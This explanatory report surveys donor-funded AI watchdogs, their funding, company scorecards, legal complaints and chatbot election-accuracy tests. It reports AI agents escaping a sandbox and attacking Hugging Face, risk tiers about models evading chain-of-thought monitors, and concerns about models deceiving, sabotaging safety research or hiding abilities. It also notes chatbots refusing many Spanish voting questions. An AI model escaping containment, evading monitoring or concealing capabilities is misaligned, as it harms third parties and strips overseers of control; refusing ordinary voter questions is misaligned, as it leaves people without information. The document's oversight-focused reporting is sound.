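# Philanthropy-funded AI watchdogs and whether they can keep pace with AI development

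## What AI watchdogs are and how foundations came to fund them

An AI watchdog is a non-governmental organisation that scrutinises artificial intelligence companies or their products and publishes its findings. Foundations and individual donors pay for most of the work. Some watchdogs check whether companies have kept to their published safety policies. Others test chatbots as a customer would use them, measure what the most advanced models can do, or send someone to work inside a company for a few weeks.

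The field is about ten years old and exists because AI companies do much of the testing of their own systems and largely decide how much of the results to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or the food supply, and that its development has outpaced the institutions that should make sure it works safely. It is still unclear whether groups that depend on donations can move fast enough to close that gap.

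AI companies write much of the material that watchdogs work from. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues count a company as frontier if its models are no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. With a new model, these companies usually publish a system card, which reports the tests they ran, the model's abilities and its known problems. A safety framework is a standing policy in which a company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At least eight companies had published one by February 2025, according to *Updates*, a dated index from the research nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In risk reports, which are more recent, a company periodically assesses the dangers its models pose and how well it contains them. Anthropic issued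 one in February 2026 and another in August.

### Regulators, safety teams, lobbyists and auditors

A regulator can compel a company to act. On 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Office became the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI, a date that the charity Founders Pledge flagged in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, government bodies that test models before release, rely on voluntary cooperation. Watchdogs do too, but unlike the institutes they have no public mandate. If a company refuses to cooperate, a watchdog can do little more than say so publicly.

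A company's own safety team has the best access, but its employer has a release date to meet. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, since the firm that judges whether a model is too risky to ship is also trying to build a more capable model, ship it quickly and hold its market position. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

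AI watchdogs start with a claim or a product and check it, whereas lobby groups start with an outcome they want. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for example, is an alliance of more than 50 organisations whose website opens with the line "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." Its members coordinate policy work and develop campaign messages "proven to move people from concern to action". Some watchdogs also try to influence policy. AlgorithmWatch in Berlin calls itself a research and advocacy organisation, and METR has sent comments on draft rules to several American agencies. They count as watchdogs because they also publish findings about how particular systems or companies behave. Donor-funded journalism is closely related. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has pledged to spend that sum on AI reporting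 by the end of 2027.

The difference between a watchdog and an auditor causes the most confusion. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For frontier AI, they also require deep and secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments of AI companies fall far short of this because they rely on public documents and products that anyone can use. When a company grants more access, it is usually under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and the company can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

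Before METR became a separate organisation, its staff tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people took this for an audit. In a 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR denied having audited either model and called the work informal pilots and research collaborations, "not providing meaningful oversight". It explained that the testers had signed non-disclosure agreements, so they had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. It added that nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release, and that the testers had too little access. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 acknowledged that they could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on particular tasks, and never saw the final version, which solved some problems better and could handle longer texts. Both improvements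 were relevant to the limitations that had held the earlier versions back in the tests.

METR could not warn the public or hold up the release, though someone who took the system card's mention of outside testers to mean an audit would have assumed that an independent body could. METR's access has grown considerably since then. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On its website, METR still calls its work with companies evaluations, incident investigations and assessments.

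### Public-interest money and algorithms in use

The older watchdogs first focused on software that was already making decisions about people in credit scoring, recruitment, policing and visa applications. They worried about bias, opacity and the lack of anyone to complain to. Most of their money came from foundations, which are charities that give away private wealth as grants.

AlgorithmWatch grew out of a debate among journalists. According to the 2017 text *AlgorithmWatch*, a paper by Nicholas Diakopoulos on how reporters might investigate black-box algorithms started the debate in early 2015, and four people (a journalist, a data journalist, a data scientist and a philosopher) began to discuss what Europe needed. They went public at a Berlin conference in 2016 with a manifesto on automated decision-making. According to notes on the research blog snurb.info, the investigations needed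 the speed and style of journalism, but newsrooms lacked the money to do them, which left room for a philanthropy-funded organisation that used a data journalist's methods.

AlgorithmWatch's founders at first worked unpaid, with no philanthropic funding. In December 2017 the organisation announced a "mid-six-digit sum" from two German foundations, the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Hans Böckler Foundation (AlgorithmWatch, 2017). It used some of the money to examine automated systems in personnel management and what they mean for workers' rights. In 2020 the Schöpflin Foundation gave it three years of core funding, which pays for an organisation as a whole rather than for one project. AlgorithmWatch (2020) planned to spend some of it on improving its fundraising.

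The AI Now Institute in the United States began in 2017, researching the social consequences of AI and the industry behind it. It has operated independently since mid-2022 and now refuses corporate donations. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups from a conservative standpoint, its earlier funders included Microsoft Research and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. By June 2024 its funding came from the Ford and Mozilla foundations, the Open Society Foundations and two organisations founded by Pierre Omidyar, Luminate and the Omidyar Network.

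Britain's version had a single large backer from the start. In March 2018 the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, committed £5 million over five years to set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, which was meant to complement regulators. The foundation had spent six months bringing together partners, including the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. That same month, a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian and the press was full of Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data. Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, remarked that public scrutiny of such technology often starts only when something goes wrong. The foundation remains the institute's main funder, and the institute's *Our funders* lists additional money from others.

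In October 2025, ten American foundations announced a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged a much larger sum, $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. MacArthur and the Omidyar Network co-chair the coalition, and the other members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a handful of companies and their leaders.

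The coalition's five priorities for the $500 million are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and the economy, and security, and only some of that work involves checking on AI companies. Some of the money is in "aligned" grants that members make from their own budgets, and some is in a pooled fund, where several donors pay into one account and a shared staff gives the money out. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pooled fund, with grants to begin in 2026, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Half a million dollars went to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies helped to found. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community-led projects in education, labour and the arts, and invited applicants who had never thought of themselves as having a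 role in AI. The announcements do not show how much of the total will reach organisations that inspect companies.

### Evaluators and the fear of catastrophe

The other group of watchdogs began with people who worried more about future models than about the algorithms already in use. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI do what its makers intend, had a team called ARC Evals that tested whether models could act on their own in dangerous ways. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and on 4 December it became a separate nonprofit called METR. Its main concern is that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Events might move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger was obvious, so METR wants early warnings based on evidence and ways to verify what developers are doing about the risk.

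METR first received funding on an institutional scale in October 2024. The Audacious Project, a funding collective housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR was to develop tests of whether models can act as autonomous agents, while RAND's work dealt mainly with misuse. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) justifies the grant by citing how quickly AI is advancing and the danger that "bad actors" would exploit it.

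Some of the donors did not specialize in AI risk. The collective includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, and its other grantees that year worked on school meals, methane and the Great Barrier Reef. METR's current supporters are just as varied. They include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, both long concerned with threats to humanity's future, as well as the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The Packard Foundation gives to METR and is also a founding member of Humanity AI, so the two groups of funders have begun to overlap.

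A second kind of organisation appeared on 15 January 2026, when Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage had spent seven years at OpenAI, where he advised on policy. He left in October 2024, convinced that companies "kind of write their own rules", as he told Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. AVERI wants every frontier company to be independently audited, but it does not intend to become the firm that carries out the audits. It works on standards, tools and incentives, and plans a few pilot audits to show that independent auditing is feasible. A paper by Brundage and colleagues, published with the launch, proposes four levels of assurance that an audit might give.

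AI auditors lacked standards to work from. AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research groups, and some of its staff helped write the forum's first standard for outside evaluations. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage called it an early "bronze standard" and said auditors would need something far more detailed. For instance, they would need to know when a company should let them see how it trains its models, and whether they should do that work on company laptops.

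At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its donors included Halcyon Futures, Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker in AI safety. Coefficient has also given $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Critics, notably Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, have objected to the overlap among donors, staff and boards.

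In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious money. It said the new funding would pay for work including incident investigations, risk assessments, tests of companies' monitoring systems, and tracking how far AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### Why donors pay

None of these groups has a product to sell. A watchdog's report is useful to the public only if anyone can read it, and then nobody has to pay for it. The company being assessed has the strongest reason to buy an assessment, but its money would give readers grounds to doubt the result. METR therefore takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It says that independent funding has been crucial to choosing its own research and helps keep that research accurate.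 It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models.

AVERI, by contrast, accepts donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier companies. Brundage defends this by saying that these donors know the industry's problems and want more accountability. Five AI developers have offered AVERI free use of their models. No single donor provides more than half of its funding.

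Governments could have paid for more of this work but were slow to act. When AVERI launched, the United States had no federal regulation of AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order directing the government to test frontier models for their hacking abilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Founders Pledge argues that the agencies now taking on such duties are small teams that need outside expertise to do their basic job. That has given donors another reason to pay. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks directed just over $1 million to five projects. Of that, $700,000 went to two nonprofits, FAR.AI and Apart Research, that were building tests of whether models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office to use in enforcement. Some public money also goes to watchdogs. METR has a small contract with the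 EU AI Office and counts Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters.

Brundage thinks customers may eventually pay part of the bill. Insurers, investors or large corporate buyers could demand an audit before they cover, fund or buy from an AI company. For now the money is charitable, and its next large source may be the AI industry itself. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, projected in September 2026 that fortunes made in AI would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic did so on 19 November. Nobody knows how much of that wealth will go to people who scrutinise AI companies, but Stan worries that their income will come to rise and fall with the companies' share prices.

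## Checking published promises and grading companies

The cheapest way to scrutinise an AI company is to compare what it has promised with what it has since published or done. This requires no access to the company, so the company cannot block it by refusing to cooperate, and anyone can repeat the comparison. Some watchdogs check one promise against one product release, while others compare companies across the whole industry and grade them.

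Since January 2026, an AI company that breaks a published promise may also be breaking California law. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, considers this a very low bar, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

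### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, most recently with its new model GPT-6 Astra. The allegedly broken promise is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to meet its duties under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers four dangers: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI defined three tiers of increasing capability for each danger except manipulation.

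On the loss-of-control scale, a Tier 1 model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model roughly equals an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading control. Publishing a model's tier would show roughly where OpenAI thinks the model falls on this scale.

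The Midas Project then checked whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had assigned none in any major release since May: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September. The system cards had no sections for the four categories. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project does not cover loss of control.

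OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. That does not explain why the tiers are missing.

The promise's wording gives OpenAI some room. The company wrote that it estimates risks by tier "where appropriate and practicable". It also promised to publish details of its assessments with each launch, though not necessarily in the system card. It never expressly promised to publish a tier number. The complaint is weakest on manipulation, where there are no tiers to report. On cyber attacks, readers can roughly infer the missing number. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the model "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems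 without a person guiding each step. The definition of cyber Tier 3 is almost the same.

The allegation is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI wrote, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* does report related tests in realistic browsing and office settings, where Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised transactions, get around controls or take other misaligned actions. But these tests compare how the two models tend to behave, while the tiers concern what a model could do if it tried to escape oversight. A better-behaved model may also be more capable of escaping.

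The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February, within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have done so. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy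 group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

In both disputes, OpenAI's defence depends on how it reads its own text. An outsider can show that the text exists and that the matching document does not, but only a court or regulator can decide which reading is binding. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, but neither accusation is publicly known to have led to one. In February the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. California sued OpenAI in November, but the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law and opens with the July break-in at Hugging Face.

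The Midas Project has also graded promises across the industry. In connection with a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies pledged to develop frameworks for managing severe risks. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, ten of them failed to publicly fulfil every part of the pledge, six received an F and none did better than a B-. The graders found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. This is a problem for the whole method, because nobody can catch a company breaking a promise that is too vague to measure.

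Companies can also edit a promise after making it, so a watchdog has to keep dated copies. *Silent Revision*, a 2026 study of safety frameworks, tries to measure changes that developers did not disclose. OpenAI has said it will publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update to its governance framework.

### A report card on OpenAI's restructuring

The *OpenAI Report Card* checks the company against a legal agreement. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for concessions. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics called Not For Private Gain, counts 20 of them. The coalition still thought the outcome went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but considered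 it a substantial improvement on the original plan. In its view, the most important concession requires the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they make decisions about safety and security.

The report card's graders reviewed the terms a year later. The California agreement gave the Foundation a year to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. Two of the Foundation's eleven directors were then not on the company's board. The card concludes that OpenAI "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Anyone can verify from public announcements that OpenAI met the minimum requirements, but the judgment about intent is the graders' opinion.

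Their section on safety is less careful. In the summary, they write that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring and has dissolved four safety teams "since then". Their longer explanation spreads the four closures over about two years, so at least one came before the agreement. The graders also suspect that OpenAI has not given its Safety and Security Committee the staff and resources the agreement requires, but they infer this mainly from the company's record over the year. Not For Private Gain (2026) raised similar doubts about staffing and access, and acknowledged that much of the relevant information is not public. The restructuring terms also require OpenAI to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and the first was due in autumn 2026.

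It is not entirely clear who produced the card. Its makers mention a letter they sent to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026, which suggests they are EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that wrote to Bonta. The Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, has publicised the coalition's letter, in which the coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its governance protects against conflicts of interest. It is also unclear who paid for the card, an awkward gap in a document that accuses OpenAI's directors of conflicts of interest.

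### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

Scorecards apply the same comparison to many companies at once. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which covers nine developers and comes out twice a year. Its fourth edition (2026) appeared in July. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology and also campaigns for restrictions on AI.

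Its staff begin with 37 indicators, each a question about one practice, such as whether outside experts test a model before release or whether the company has a whistleblowing policy. They sort the indicators into six domains and gather evidence from system cards, research papers, news reports and scores on public safety tests. They also send each company a questionnaire. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

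Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know. The experts include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, though Encode's general counsel had publicly disputed OpenAI's defence in February. Within a domain, the experts can weight the indicators as they like, and their individual grades stay confidential. The institute averages the experts' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

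OpenAI's result shows how this works. On the American grade scale a B- is worth 2.7 points, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0 and a D+ 1.3. OpenAI received:

- a C+ for risk assessment and for safety frameworks
- a C for current harms and for governance
- a D+ for existential safety, which is about plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- a B- for information sharing

These letters average 2.1, but the published score is 2.28, probably because the institute averages the numbers behind the letters and seems to round each letter down. Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. By the same rule, 2.28 falls just short of a C+. The report's table gives OpenAI a C, down from the previous edition, but the text gives it a C+, which would mean no change. If one reviewer had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in one domain, its score would have reached about 2.3, so small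 changes between editions mean little.

Weighting domains equally can also make an indicator count for more if its domain has fewer of them. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each existential-safety indicator would make up about 4% of the total and each information-sharing indicator less than 2%. The institute's priorities therefore influence the ranking before grading begins. One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own questionnaire, and another for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

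No company has scored above a C+ in the scorecard's last two editions. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Checking whether companies keep their promises would not reveal this, because a company can still keep a promise it has weakened. The scorecard does reveal it because the reviewers grade against fixed standards and 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from the previous edition.

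### Counting disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower scope. It measures how much a company tells the public about its foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that other products build on. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the index, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition. This edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

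In this index, the research team decides whether each disclosure meets a written criterion, and no expert panel grades a company's overall conduct. For example, the first indicator covers how a developer acquired its training data. For its o3 model, OpenAI cited publicly available internet material, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this general answer a zero.

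The team invites companies to submit their own reports and discusses the scores with them. Seven of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition did so, and the team compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The team tried using AI agents to search for information, which helped, but people still reviewed everything the agents found. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had already finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

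The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The team substantially rewrote the indicators, which may explain part of the drop, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the two companies shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

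### Why the two rankings differ

Eight companies appear in both scorecards. The table ranks them against each other and leaves out the companies that only one scorecard covers.

| Company | AI Safety Index grade and score, July 2026 | Safety rank among the eight | Transparency rank among the eight, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2 | 3 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 3 | 2 |
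| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 4 | 5 |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | 5 | 6 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 8 | 7 |

The two rankings mostly agree, and Anthropic leads both. DeepSeek's position differs the most between them. It releases its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. The transparency team awards a point for this, but it can also lower a company's safety grade. The safety reviewers consider whether a company stops users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard once the weights are public. They also look for a published safety framework, which DeepSeek does not have.

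xAI does somewhat better on safety than on transparency, partly because it has published a safety framework, even though the reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI and Google swap places. The safety reviewers gave OpenAI credit for testing a broad range of risks and working with outside testers, but its transparency score had dropped by 14 points since 2024, compared with 6 for Google.

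The choice of companies matters even more than the choice of questions. IBM, the transparency index's best performer, is not in the safety index because the Future of Life Institute selects mainly companies with the most capable models. Companies that sell mostly to other businesses tend to disclose more. They earn about five times as many points as the rest on questions about data, labour and computing power, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. No frontier developer had an exemplary score on either index.

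The evidence also dates from different times. The transparency team scored o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, but two months after it published, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.3-Codex. The team calls the project annual, but its editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, with gaps of seven and nineteen months. The latest edition took a year to produce. The Future of Life Institute has kept to a faster schedule, with editions in winter 2025 and summer 2026, but its most recent grades predate GPT-5.6 and Astra. In early December 2026, the summer edition was still the newest on its website. Smaller projects have fallen further behind. When the summer edition came out, AI Lab Watch, a tracker by Zach Stein-Perlman that the institute draws on, had not been updated since September 2025.

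### Paperwork and practice

One objection to scorecards is that they reward companies for producing documents, and the transparency index itself provides good evidence of this. Wan and colleagues found that companies which wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, and they acknowledge that effort strongly influences the results. The safety index has a milder version of the problem. Four companies with no safety framework still gained some credit in that domain for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

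Anthropic came first in five of the six domains and received a B- for current harms, which includes military use. Yet the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) considers this the central contradiction of the index. Such results are possible because averaging lets good marks for publishing policies offset a serious concern about how customers use the product.

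The transparency team can answer that it set out to measure disclosure, and that companies reveal new facts in response to its questions. In 2024, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public benefits from that even if the companies did it for the score.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to defend, since readers will naturally take a safety grade as a judgement about safety. The institute says it designed its indicators around what companies disclose, and that reviewers can look past a well-written policy. They did so with Meta. Its whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks, but its overall assessment suffered because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars people from criticising it. In 2026 the institute also added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious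 incidents. These changes help where journalists, courts or whistleblowers have already revealed something. Otherwise, the institute accepts that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

The Hugging Face break-in showed how much can depend on that assumption. OpenAI wrote in its May framework that it runs models in closed-off test environments called sandboxes, restricts outgoing connections by default, and monitors the sandboxes continuously. In July its agents escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The AI Safety Index had also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July.

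The reviewers had pointed out that OpenAI's models were widely used inside the company before outside testing finished, which left that use largely unexamined. This was only part of the problem, but the reviewers were working from documents and a questionnaire, and could not have learned from either that the sandbox leaked.

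## Testing the products people use

Watchdogs can find out how a chatbot behaves by using it, without relying on what its maker says about it. Testers write questions, or open accounts that appear to belong to a particular kind of user, such as a teenager. They put the questions to each product, save the answers and rate them against a standard. They usually report a failure rate, the share of answers that were wrong or harmful.

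Samples tend to be small when people rate the answers. In 2024, for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, more than 40 election officials and AI experts posed 26 questions to five models and rated the 130 answers for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. Testers with tens of thousands of answers often use another AI model to rate them, which makes mistakes of its own.

### Seven chatbots and the rules for voting

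Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Page Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The consultancy Dewey Digital took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters type. It asked about 63 close races and had collected 151,872 answers by 20 October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presented interim results on 26 October, just over a week before the vote.

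In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or out of date. Some errors were harmless, but 5.9% of all answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Accuracy varied more by product than by question. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Gardner gave no separate rates for the other four products, but they would have averaged about 7% if all seven answered the same number of questions.

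The products also did worse in Spanish. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) kept dated records of AI answers, so it could search them for a problem that came to light later. On 20 October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating survey data. Two days later, IFPG's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) counted 869 stored answers that quoted Wedgewood's figures, most with links to websites that compile polls. Copilot had repeated the figures 298 times and Gemini 13 times.

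Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the American broadcaster NPR, the company pointed out that IFPG had done part of its research through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to send questions straight to a model. Anthropic said some of the consumer product's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

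Objections like Anthropic's are sometimes justified. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports on tests of chatbots around three German state elections in 2024. Between 45% and 60% of Gemini's answers through the API were inaccurate, but ordinary users would hardly have seen those errors because Gemini blocked election questions so effectively in a browser. Consumer versions are not always safer, though. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to extract harmful content from four chatbots, testing the API and consumer versions separately. Meta AI's consumer version had a filter that blocked harmful requests before the model responded, while Gemini's added essentially no protection. IFPG was therefore right to compare the two versions of Claude, though outsiders can't easily assess an internal comparison.

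### How precise is a 14% error rate?

A failure rate is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of answers. Gardner did not state the size of the October sample, so suppose it contained 400 answers and 56 of them, or 14%, were wrong. The standard 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the error rate and n is the number of answers. With p = 0.14 and n = 400, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, which gives a range of 10.6% to 17.4%. Since n is under a square root, halving the margin to 1.7 points takes four times as many answers. The testers would have to ask another 1,200 questions.

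Rates for single products are less certain because each is based on only part of the sample. If the testers split 400 questions evenly among seven products, each product would get about 57. The margin of error would be about 12 points for Claude's rate of one in three and 11 for Copilot's one in four, so nobody could say which was worse. ChatGPT's rate of one in ten would still be clearly better than Claude's.

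The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but they often are not. AlgorithmWatch found that chatbots tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a chatbot has the wrong deadline for Michigan, asking it 50 times adds 50 errors to the count but very little information, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

A larger sample also does nothing about the choice of questions or the definition of an error. Other tests of election answers from the same period produced very different numbers:

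- ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, classed 29% of answers to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Only 12% were inaccurate or outdated.
- Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
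- The nonprofit States United found verifiable factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers in autumn 2025 and in none the following winter. Google AI's rate fell from 6.9% to zero.

A chatbot that makes no errors in 300 answers could still have a true error rate as high as 1%. States United also found that ChatGPT left out candidates in nearly 90% of its answers about governors' races, but evidently did not count these omissions as factual errors. The studies' different definitions of an error explain much of the gap between error rates of zero and 36%, so it would be a mistake to read the results as a trend.

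### Teenagers in distress

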